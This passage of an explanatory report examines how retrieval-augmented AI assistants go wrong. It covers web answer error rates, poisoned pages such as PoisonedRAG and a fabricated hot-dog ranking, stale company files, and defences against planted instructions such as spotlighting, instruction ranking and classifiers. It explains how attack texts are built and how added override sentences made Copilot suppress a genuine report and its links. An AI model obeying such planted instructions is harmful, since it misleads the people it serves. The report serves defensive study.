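Few figures exist on how many connectors have excessive access. Hyrax's *MCP 2026-07-28 Goes Stateless* (2026) cites a survey by the security company Astrix in which only 8.5% of MCP servers used OAuth. That figure measures how programs sign in, not how much they can access. The other 91.5% are not necessarily over-privileged, since a traditional key can be limited to reading one table and an OAuth token can cover a whole account.

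A company can estimate the excess for its own connectors by comparing the operations that a credential permits with those that appear in the logs:

unused share = 1 − (operations used) / (operations permitted)

If a credential permits 40 operations and the assistant used 6 of them in three months, 85% went unused. Some of the other 34 may be needed only once a year, and the percentage gives equal weight to deleting a table and listing one. The unused operations that can write, delete or send are therefore a sensible place for an administrator to start.

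## How reliable are answers drawn from the open web?

An assistant whose credentials limit what it can read and change can still give wrong answers. Suppose an employee asks how many weeks of parental leave the law guarantees her, and the assistant searches the web. The page it finds may be false or out of date. The search may pick a poor page, such as a law firm's guide to another country's rules, when a better one exists. Even if the search finds the government's own page, the model may misread it, for example by giving the figure for adoption leave.

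These causes need different remedies. A model that reads more accurately will make fewer mistakes with the government's page, but it may also repeat the claims on a false page more faithfully. Most published error rates combine all three causes.

### What the error rates measure

The best-known figure comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which reports that 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the study. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

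Sourcing was the most common fault, at 31%. It includes answers that cite nothing and answers whose citations don't support them. One product accounts for much of it:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Excluding Gemini would have lowered the headline figure from 45% to about 34%. The rate of significant accuracy problems varied much less between assistants, from 18% to 22%, so 20% is a better guide than 45% to how often the answers got facts wrong.

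The report includes examples of all three causes but no counts. Copilot wrote that a bird-flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 BBC article. Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla on a satirical column. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder case after a man's exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way.

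Answers about fast-moving stories had the most problems. Excluding sourcing issues, 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Early death tolls stay online after reporters have revised them.

The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but they are now a poor guide to current products. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the BBC's two rounds of testing, which were only about six months apart.

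Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, did try to separate the causes. Over 14 days in February 2026, they turned each day's BBC articles into multiple-choice questions, 2,100 in all, in six languages. They put the questions to six chatbots with web search switched on. On average, the chatbots answered about 88% correctly, ranging from 69% for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

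About 12% of the chatbots' answers were wrong. More than 70% of these errors came from retrieval, meaning that the chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant one. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always gave the correct answer.

The models wrote fluent Hindi but chose their sources poorly. Their accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. In Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages reported different details.

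These scores are close to a best case. The BBC is easy for search engines to find, and five answer options help a model that is unsure. Removing the options from one day's questions lowered the best systems' scores by 11% to 13%. The test also can't detect a false page, because the BBC's article defines the right answer.

Some wrong answers start with a mistake in the user's question. The researchers changed a detail in some questions, as if the user had half-remembered a story. Accuracy fell from between 88% and 96% to between 19% and 70%, and the most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The model that noticed the most false details caught 80% of them but ranked second in accuracy. The most accurate model caught 59% but made up for it by searching better.

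Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This is more consistent with Suzgun and colleagues' results than it seems, because an answer that makes ten separate claims, each with a 96% chance of being right, has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.96^10) of containing at least one error.

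The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of those questions and found that no model repeated the main falsehoods on sensitive topics. But some models presented old rules as current, or gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The employee asking about her leave could easily get either kind of wrong answer.

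### Pages written to be believed

Someone who wants an assistant to give a false answer can publish a page that states it. The page needs no instructions to the model, so a filter that looks for planted instructions has nothing to find. (A site can use both methods. Khodayari and colleagues found one with 540 pages that told AI systems to treat the page as the authority on its topic and trust no other source.)

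*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of this attack. The attack works only if the software retrieves the false text for the question the attacker has chosen and the model then gives the answer the attacker wants.

The researchers built the text in two parts, one to make the model give the false answer and one to get the text retrieved. For the first part, a language model wrote a short passage supporting the false answer. The researchers tested whether a model given only this passage would produce that answer, and generated a new passage if it didn't. For the second part, they put the question in front of the passage. Chang and colleagues compared this older method with their own.

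In one experiment, researchers added five false texts per question to collections of millions of documents, and the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. The software retrieved five texts for each question, so the false ones could fill the whole context and leave the model nothing to compare them with. The researchers put their texts directly into the collection, but an attacker on the web has to get a page indexed and ranked by a search engine that may consider much more than the page's similarity to the question.

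In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain found that it could be easy to get AI tools to repeat false claims from the web. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) quotes his account. He spent 20 minutes writing an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. He made up everything in it, including the South Dakota championship on which he based the ranking. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools then told users how good he was at eating hot dogs. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that his site doesn't get much traffic and that he had heard people were doing the same thing across the web.

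His experiment shows that one page can be enough, but he chose an unusually easy subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed no search interest in the subject.

False claims about real events are harder to pass off as true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test the American broadcaster ran in July with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

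Six chatbots with web access corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The first page of results from four search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%). NPR failed a results page only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. This standard is generous to the search engines, so the chatbots' lead is fairly convincing. However, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised their combined failure rate.

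The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots and failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries were mostly right, while Bing's were mostly wrong. Google objected that such leading questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. Google has a fair point about how often people see these errors, but users who ask leading questions most need correcting.

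### Why thinly covered topics are easiest to manipulate

A false page, like a hostile email, has to compete with accurate text for a place in the model's context. This is easier on topics that few or no accurate pages cover, which researchers call data voids. If the software keeps five pages and only two accurate ones exist, three places are open to false ones. If no accurate pages exist, the false page may be all the model reads on the topic. The model probably learned little about the topic in training either, so it may have nothing to check the page against.

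Only a handful of web pages may cover a small company, a rare illness or a candidate in a local election, as with hot-dog contests for journalists. Few people will ask about those contests, but people who ask about the other subjects may act on the answer. Coverage of any subject can also be thin for a few hours after something happens, until reporters catch up.

Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that none had addressed, Abu-Fadel reports. The failure rate was more than three times as high without a fact-check. Fact-checkers tend to pick stories that are already spreading, and these probably attract other good coverage too, so the fact-checks may not account for the whole difference.

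### The dispute over the Pravda network

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda was trying to influence chatbots instead of human readers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, as cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time.

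Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* in August 2025. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to sites in the Pravda network, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. The researchers found little evidence that the network had successfully planted content for chatbots to repeat, and concluded that chatbots cite it mainly where reputable coverage is missing.

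The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard picks claims it knows to be false and words each one in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. If a chatbot writes propaganda in response to the third kind, that is not a retrieval failure. NewsGuard also sells its ratings, so it has some financial interest in the problem looking large.

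Wack's results suggest that chatbots mostly don't repeat the network's stories on subjects that reputable outlets cover well, as they would if sheer volume were enough. In NPR's test, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search links did. So the evidence favours the academics' explanation of why chatbots repeat these claims. But a data void does no harm until someone fills it, and a network that publishes thousands of articles a day is well placed to do so first. NewsGuard may be right about the network's purpose, even if its figure overstates the network's success.

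### Approved sites and source ranking

An organisation can limit its assistant's web search to a list of approved sites, which restores some of the selection a curator would do. Such a list would have excluded Germain's article, and one government site might be enough for the question about statutory leave. However, someone has to maintain the list, and the assistant can't answer questions that the listed sites don't cover. An English-speaking team might also leave out the local outlets that a Hindi speaker needs.

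Approved sites also contain unsuitable pages. In the EBU study, the German broadcaster ARD found assistants citing its audience forums instead of its journalism, and Gemini used a satirical Radio France segment as evidence about Elon Musk. A list of approved sites also doesn't exclude old pages. Most lists would include the BBC, and with it the BBC's 2006 article about the vaccine trial.

A blocklist reduces coverage less, but it stops only sites that someone has already identified. Not every product applies one. Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from Russian outlets under EU sanctions, and three produced full summaries with links and quotes, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Some did so after opening pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions. The testers requested these outlets by name, so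 the test doesn't show how often chatbots would use them unprompted.

Source ranking is a softer control. The software adds a measure of trust to the measure of similarity:

score(q, d) = similarity(q, d) + w × trust(d)

Search software can score each page by adding its similarity to the question to w times its trust rating, so a larger w gives trust more weight. Suppose a false page has a similarity of 0.90 and a trust rating of 0.1, while a government page has a similarity of 0.80 and a trust rating of 0.9. The government page ranks higher once w exceeds 0.125. If w is very large, though, the software will return trusted pages that barely address the question.

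Ranking helps only if a trustworthy page exists, so it is weakest on topics with little reliable coverage. It also favours large, established sites over a local newspaper that may have better information. Google has worked on this problem for decades, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) notes that its search places academic and government sites above commercial ones for health questions. It is unclear whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results, apply the same standards. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that they generally cite credible sources but select them independently of the ordinary ranking.

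### Agreement among sources

Another control is to accept a claim only if several sources agree on it. If three sources each have a 20% chance of being wrong and are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still 20%, even though their agreement makes the claim look more reliable.

Copying a claim across many sites takes little effort, and propaganda networks do it on purpose. In one of NPR's examples, a video impersonating the French magazine *Le Point* claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media then spread it. Meta AI attributed the story to *Le Point*, which never published it. A program that checked the claim by counting pages would have found many that agreed. The five texts in *PoisonedRAG* would also pass a simple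 vote.

The software should therefore count origins instead of pages, but origins are hard to trace. A rewritten article has different wording and may not credit its source. Hundreds of honest news outlets may also run the same agency report, and a strict rule would treat all of them as one source. If the rule required more than one origin, a true story that only one newspaper had broken would fail until others confirmed it.

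Counting sources can favor the wrong side even when the sources are independent. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only rebuttal was in Turkish. A chatbot found the rebuttal and used it, but a majority vote among sources would have rejected it. The reasons a source gives therefore sometimes have to count for more than the number of sources on each side.

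### Citations

A citation lets the user check whether the model read the page correctly, but not whether the page is true. An assistant that praised Germain's eating and linked to his article would have cited its source correctly while repeating a false claim.

Citations are also less dependable than they look. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that nearly one claim in nine had no support in the pages cited for it. NPR reported that only a small fraction of these were fabricated and the rest lacked a citation, so the figure measures how many claims readers can't check rather than how many are false. The Finnish broadcaster Yle, which took part in the EBU study, complained of "ceremonial citations" that make an answer look well researched but don't support it. Perplexity once listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT for an answer about the Gulf of Mexico but used only three.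 One of the nine was about a mumps outbreak in 2012.

The main burden falls on the user, who has to open the links. An employee who checks every claim saves little time by asking the assistant. Software can do some of this work by comparing each claim with the cited passage and removing unsupported ones, but this takes more computing and slows the answer. Caulfield suggests a less demanding method, asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again, and finds that the second answer is usually better.

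### Declining to answer

An assistant that finds no good source can say so. NewsGuard's yearly audits show how useful this is, because they cover a period in which chatbots stopped doing it. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* gives the figures, and the share of correct answers can be worked out by subtraction.

| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
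| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected it | 51% | 65% |

False answers in the audit nearly doubled, rising by 17 percentage points, and reports of the audit focused on that increase. Correct answers also rose, by 14 points, so the earlier refusals had prevented almost as many correct answers as false ones. This comparison is rough because the claims changed from one year to the next.

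Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs her c, and no answer is worth nothing. The assistant should then answer only if its chance p of being right satisfies:

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 80%. At that threshold, the models in Wack's study should have answered questions about fact-checked stories, where they were right 93% of the time, and declined the rest, where they were right 76% of the time. For questions asked out of idle curiosity, where a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold drops to 50%, and they should have answered both kinds. In practice the software has to estimate the chance of being right, and the number of independent sources is a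 better clue than the model's confident tone, which is no help.

A chatbot's refusal to answer can also serve censorship. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to correct pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

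An assistant can also give a partial answer that reports what it found and how weak the evidence is. For Germain's contest, it could have replied that the only source was an article by the man who claimed to have won. Such a warning has to come first in the answer. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation of the story about Ukrainian soldiers, but only in the sixth paragraph, after presenting the claim as *Le Point*'s reporting.

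## What goes wrong when an organisation's own files are retrieved as they stand?

Old policies, rejected drafts and spare copies in a company's files can lead an assistant to a wrong answer, even though most people who write those files are honest. Suppose the employee asks again how much parental leave she gets, and the software finds three texts in the shared drive and her mailbox. The similarity scores in this example are invented.

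| Text | Leave | Date | Similarity to her question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old edition of the handbook | 12 weeks | January 2023 | 0.86 |
| Proposal that management rejected | 20 weeks | June 2026 | 0.83 |
| Notice from human resources | 16 weeks | January 2026 | 0.71 |

The notice is the only text with the right answer, but the software ranks it last. The old handbook has a section on parental leave whose first sentence almost repeats her question. The notice is a short email announcing that the figure in section 4.2 rises to sixteen weeks, and it doesn't contain the words "parental leave". If the software keeps only the top two texts, the model never receives the right answer.

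*Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives an example from software security. In a collection of 2,300 documents, a search about a vulnerability found the original warning, but the note announcing the fix ranked 420th because it was worded like a routine release. The assistant therefore answered that the flaw had not been fixed.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search ranks an outdated version above a current one with almost the same wording. The test used facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Across 468 questions about current facts, similarity search put an outdated version first 53% of the time, and keyword search 59%.

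### Threads, amendments and copies

Email threads are also difficult to search because a reply may make sense only alongside earlier messages. For example, a manager agrees on Monday that an employee's leave will start on 1 March, then writes on Thursday, "Sorry, it will have to be the 15th." The second message mentions neither leave nor March, so a search for the date her leave starts may return only the first. Indexing each thread as a single item helps, but the software splits long threads, which can separate the two messages again.

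Sometimes no single document contains the whole answer. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) describes a construction project in which documents from 2020, 2022 and 2024 successively changed the required grade of concrete. The right answer is one grade for the station and possibly a lower one for separate retaining walls, and finding it requires following the changes through all three.

Duplicate files take up places among the retrieved chunks. If the drive holds five copies of the old handbook and the software keeps five chunks, the notice cannot reach the model. Deleting near-duplicates automatically is risky. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared statements with rewordings of them and with statements that contradicted them. The contradictions were slightly closer to the originals (an average similarity of 0.81, against 0.80 for the rewordings), because changing one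 number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it. Yadav sells a product that addresses this problem and used only 54 such pairs, but the overlap is large enough that a program deleting by similarity would remove new policies along with old copies.

People often can't tell which version of a file is current either. OpenSource Connections gives the example of an engineering specification with "FINAL" in its name, a date that disagrees with the file's modification date, and 17 other versions.

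### When the retrieved text does not hold the answer

In *Sufficient Context*, a Google-led study of what models do when a search doesn't return the answer, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient for a question if the information in it makes some answer plausible, even if that answer is false. The old handbook on its own is therefore sufficient context for the question about leave, and it leads to the wrong answer. The handbook and the notice together, without dates, are insufficient because they contradict each other. A check for sufficient context can catch missing information and open contradictions, but it will pass an outdated file retrieved on its own.

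Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question in 93% of 115 difficult, human-labelled examples. The researchers then used it to sort questions from three public test sets by whether their context was sufficient. Retrieval made models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. When the context was insufficient, models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

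They also answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly, by guessing or drawing on their training, so an assistant that declined whenever the context was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency check with the model's own estimate of its confidence. Declining makes more sense for questions about a company's private rules, because a model can't have learned them in training.

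### When the sources disagree

*DRAGged into Conflicts*, by Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues at Google (2025), also tests how models handle contradictory sources. It uses 458 questions with about nine web results each, and experts recorded whether and why the results disagreed. In 62 cases the cause was outdated information, and the right response was to give the newer fact. The best model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, responded appropriately to 74% of the questions involving outdated or false information. Telling it the type of conflict raised this only to 80%, whereas for differences of opinion the same hint raised it from 36% to 88%. This suggests that models mostly didn't need to be told to prefer newer facts, and that their remaining errors had other causes. One was hedging between the old figure and the new one.

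More recent results are less encouraging. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, gathered 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed in medicine, law, software or online platform policy. For the questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval, they tested whether it kept its answer when given one genuine but outdated document. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

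The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When two open models received an outdated medical document with no instruction to trust it, they changed 30% and 37% of their correct answers. When they were told to follow the document over prior knowledge, they changed 66% and 75%. Developers often write such instructions to stop a model from inventing things, but the instructions also make it more likely to abandon a correct answer when a document is outdated.

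### Tests on company data

Salesforce built one of the first large tests that resemble a company's own files. In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) simulated a software company with 530 employees and 39,190 items, including chat messages, meeting transcripts, documents and code changes. Answering a question usually required combining several items. For example, finding everyone who reviewed a plan meant consulting the document, the chat about it and the transcript of a meeting.

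The best system on the HERB test, an agent running on GPT-4o, scored 33 out of 100. When given exactly the evidence they needed, with no searching, GPT-4o scored 62 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86, up from 25 as a searching agent. Better search would therefore have closed most of Gemini's gap to a perfect score, but less than half of GPT-4o's. HERB also has 699 questions that can't be answered from the files, and the agents recognised between 6% and 64% of them as unanswerable.

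Those models are now old. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, May 2026) is a larger test with about 500,000 synthetic documents from nine sources. Chat and email make up nearly 80% of the collection, and 1% comes from the wiki, where a company keeps its more carefully written pages. The researchers planted near-duplicates with altered facts and moved some files to the wrong folders. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers using three search methods.

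| Questions | Keyword search | Embedding search | Agent with command-line tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 69% correct | 51% | 61% |
| Documents contradict each other (20) | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Every relevant document needed (20) | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| Answer not in the files (20) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Keyword search probably did best because company files are full of project names and acronyms that rarely appear in the training data of embedding models. Twenty questions are too few to be sure that the perfect scores on missing answers reflect a big improvement on HERB. A system that failed one time in ten would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time. Sun and most of the other researchers work for Onyx, an AI software company. They generated the documents with language models, and the resulting chat threads stay on topic more than real ones do.

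### What an insider can change

Anyone who can edit a shared folder can change what a language model tells their colleagues. The simplest way is to alter a figure in an existing document, such as a handbook. An employee who cannot edit that document can add a competing one, as *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) showed with Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Researchers tested Copilot with an invented company in which a saleswoman wanted the sales director to close a profitable region. She shared a false report showing a fall in sales. This failed at first because Copilot presented both the false report and the genuine one, with links to each. When she added a sentence claiming that her report overrode all others, Copilot gave only her figures. A further sentence made it omit the link to her report. Another, which labelled the subject confidential, made Copilot refuse to discuss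 the region's sales at all, even though the genuine report was still available.

Copilot kept using the false report for a short time after it was deleted, because its index lagged behind the drive. The delay for deleted files ranged from 42 seconds to nearly three minutes. During that time the link in the answer no longer worked, so the director could not check the report. If the director pastes the false figures into a planning document, Copilot may later retrieve them from there, under the director's name, even though the original report is gone.

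Microsoft's product has changed since 2024, so the exact sentences and timings may no longer apply, but the underlying weakness has lasted longer. EchoLeak in 2025 and ReLeak in December 2026 both relied on Copilot following instructions it had retrieved from outsiders' emails. A colleague's document gives an attacker a further advantage because it looks like ordinary company business.

### Ranking by date

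An obvious remedy for old files is to favour new ones. The software can add a bonus that halves with each year of a document's age:

score(q, d) = similarity(q, d) + w × 0.5^(age of d in years)

In December 2026 the three texts about leave are roughly four years, half a year and one year old, so their bonuses are 0.06w, 0.71w and 0.5w. The old handbook still ranks first if w is below about 0.05, and the rejected proposal ranks first if w is above that. The notice doesn't rank first at any weight, because the proposal is both newer and closer to the question. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) makes the related point that sorting only by arrival date can sacrifice relevance. Dates can also mislead, since copying the 2023 handbook to a new folder may give it today's date.

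This kind of ranking helps somewhat when the dates are right. Ahmed and colleagues found that the share of correct answers that models abandoned then fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small without dates, and wrong dates could favour the outdated document.

Moving the old version down the list also leaves it in the model's context. When Murshed reordered the top two results by date, the current fact came first 93% of the time instead of 46%. But the top five results still included both versions for 97% of questions, and one of the two models tested gave worse answers than without the reordering. Keeping the old version out of the results is safer.

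### Owners, versions and expiry dates

The software can exclude an old version only after identifying it as replaced, which is difficult to do from the text. One of Murshed's methods matched documents by exact names, and its success rate fell from 97% to 17% when later statements used shortened names. The person who publishes a new handbook already knows which version it replaces and can record that in a few seconds.

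This is a good reason to give every source a named owner, who marks each document as a draft, current or withdrawn and links it to whatever it replaces. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system that returns only published documents, so drafts and archived versions never reach the model. For the question about leave, this would remove the rejected proposal and the old handbook, leaving the notice. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has a model compare each new file with similar existing ones and ask the user to settle any contradiction. This catches contradictions while someone who understands them is present, but the company has to limit who may settle them, or the saleswoman could withdraw the genuine report.

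An expiry date is more useful to a model than a publication date. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old guidance with a current date either before or after it lapsed, and the models' answers changed only a little. When the text also gave the expiry date, the larger Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The software should attach the period of validity to every chunk.

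If the owner can't know when a rule will end, the expiry date can be a deadline for review. If nobody has confirmed the document by then, the assistant either stops using it or warns that it is unconfirmed. Stopping is safer for a medical procedure, while a warning is probably enough for the canteen's opening hours.

When a file is deleted, every copy that the software made needs to be deleted too, including index entries and stored answers. Documents that people wrote from those answers are harder to trace, but a log of which files each answer used gives the owner somewhere to start. Assistants should also show the source's date and status in the answer, so that an employee who reads "twelve weeks, according to the 2023 handbook" has a reason to check whether the figure is still current.

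At five minutes per document, checking 500,000 documents every year would take about 41,700 hours annually, or 23 people working full time. Few companies will pay for that, and most old chat messages aren't worth checking. OpenSource Connections suggests auditing existing content, holding authors to a standard and leaving outdated repositories out of the index.

A company can also keep a small collection of checked documents for questions where a mistake would be serious, such as those about pay, leave and safety, and have the assistant search it first. Checking 200 documents twice a year, at half an hour each, takes 200 hours a year. The files that matter most still need the curation that connecting the whole drive seemed to make unnecessary. The company also needs to reassign documents when their owner leaves. Otherwise their review dates will pass, and the assistant will either stop answering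 from them or attach a warning that employees soon learn to ignore.

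## Can models and filters be made to ignore planted instructions?

A company can't stop strangers from writing to its employees. Once the assistant has retrieved a stranger's email, the outcome depends largely on whether the model follows the instructions in it. The probability that it does is P(obeyed) in the earlier leak formula. Developers try to lower that probability by marking retrieved text as data or by training the model to ignore commands in it. They can also screen the text before the model reads it, or check each action before the assistant carries it out.

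### How researchers measure a defence

Researchers usually measure a defence by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate can mislead on its own, because an assistant that refuses to read any email would have a rate of zero but couldn't help with the user's email. They therefore also count how many of the user's tasks the assistant completes and how often the defence flags harmless content.

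In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence they had built. No attack succeeded in their test cases, and the false alarm rate was between 2% and 5%. The assistant completed 76% of users' tasks while under attack, so nearly a quarter failed even though no attack succeeded. Some of those tasks would probably have failed anyway, since assistants also make mistakes when they aren't under attack.

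A success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A rate of 1% sounds low, but over 100 independent attempts it gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) gave success rates for different numbers of attempts in February 2026. VentureBeat reports these:

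| What the model was doing | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Operating a graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Operating a graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Coding in a restricted environment | 200 | Off | 0% |

Repeated attempts raised the attack success rate more than fourfold, to 79%, but this took 200 attempts. Eight would have been enough if the attempts had been independent. More were needed presumably because some of the test's scenarios were easy to attack, while nearly every attack failed in others.

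The last row shows that the same model can have very different rates in different jobs. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because an attack that works 1.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing in all of 200 independent attempts.

### Marking retrieved text as data

One inexpensive defence is to make retrieved text look different from the developer's instructions and tell the model never to obey text with that appearance. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of this at Microsoft. The first puts special symbols before and after the retrieved text. The second replaces every space with an unusual character, so a passage reads "leave^begins^in^March". The third encodes the whole text, for example in base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits that capable models can decode.

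The researchers wrote 1,000 documents containing instructions to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them with no defence, it obeyed 50% to 60% of the time. Telling it not to follow instructions in the document made almost no difference. Adding symbols at the start and end of the document roughly halved the rate, replacing its spaces cut the rate to 3.1%, and encoding it brought the rate to zero. In question answering, the rate was 8% with the spaces replaced and 1.8% with encoding.

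Each version has a drawback. An attacker who learns which symbols mark the text can use them too. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well. Replacing the spaces did not measurably lower scores on four standard language tests, but it works poorly for some material, such as computer code.

Google's researchers tried the method on email for its Gemini models, inserting a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the method worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, and would probably work poorly in some languages. If so, the markers garbled the command but left the email clear enough to summarise, and the model had not really learned to treat marked text as data. A command that survives the garbling could still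 take effect.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source. The model should put the developer's instructions first and the user's second, and should not follow instructions in retrieved text. In a typical training example, a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a command to do something else, and the training rewards the model for writing the summary.

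Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to produce effective planted instructions that targeted sensitive information, then trained Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. The company reports that attacks succeeded much less often after this training, without a significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

The ranking is easy to apply when an email conflicts with the user's request. It helps less when an employee asks the assistant to "deal with the emails from human resources", because a forged email looks much like a real one.

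Training also can't cover every wording an attacker might use, and developers can estimate how much it has helped only by testing the model.

### Screening and cleaning the text

A classifier can read each retrieved text before the main model does and block anything that looks like a planted instruction. Classifiers are popular because companies can add them without changing the main model. But Microsoft's classifier missed the email used in the EchoLeak attack. A stricter one might have caught it, though it would also have blocked more genuine mail.

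False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one email in 10,000 contains planted instructions, and that a classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary emails. Among 10,000 emails, it will flag about 100 ordinary ones and, on average, slightly less than one hostile one, so about 99% of its warnings will be false. If the software silently withholds every flagged email, the assistant will miss about 100 ordinary messages that the employee may need it to read. If the software asks her to review them, she will probably soon approve them all without looking.

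A list of forbidden phrases is a cruder filter. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C advises developers to be wary of such lists because attackers can rephrase an instruction endlessly.

Software can also strip out text that a human reader would not see, such as comments in a page's code or white type on a white background. This would remove most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. But it can also remove useful hidden text, such as the image descriptions that websites provide for blind readers. It also does not stop instructions written in visible text, and an attacker has little need to hide them when the victim never opens the email, as in EchoLeak.

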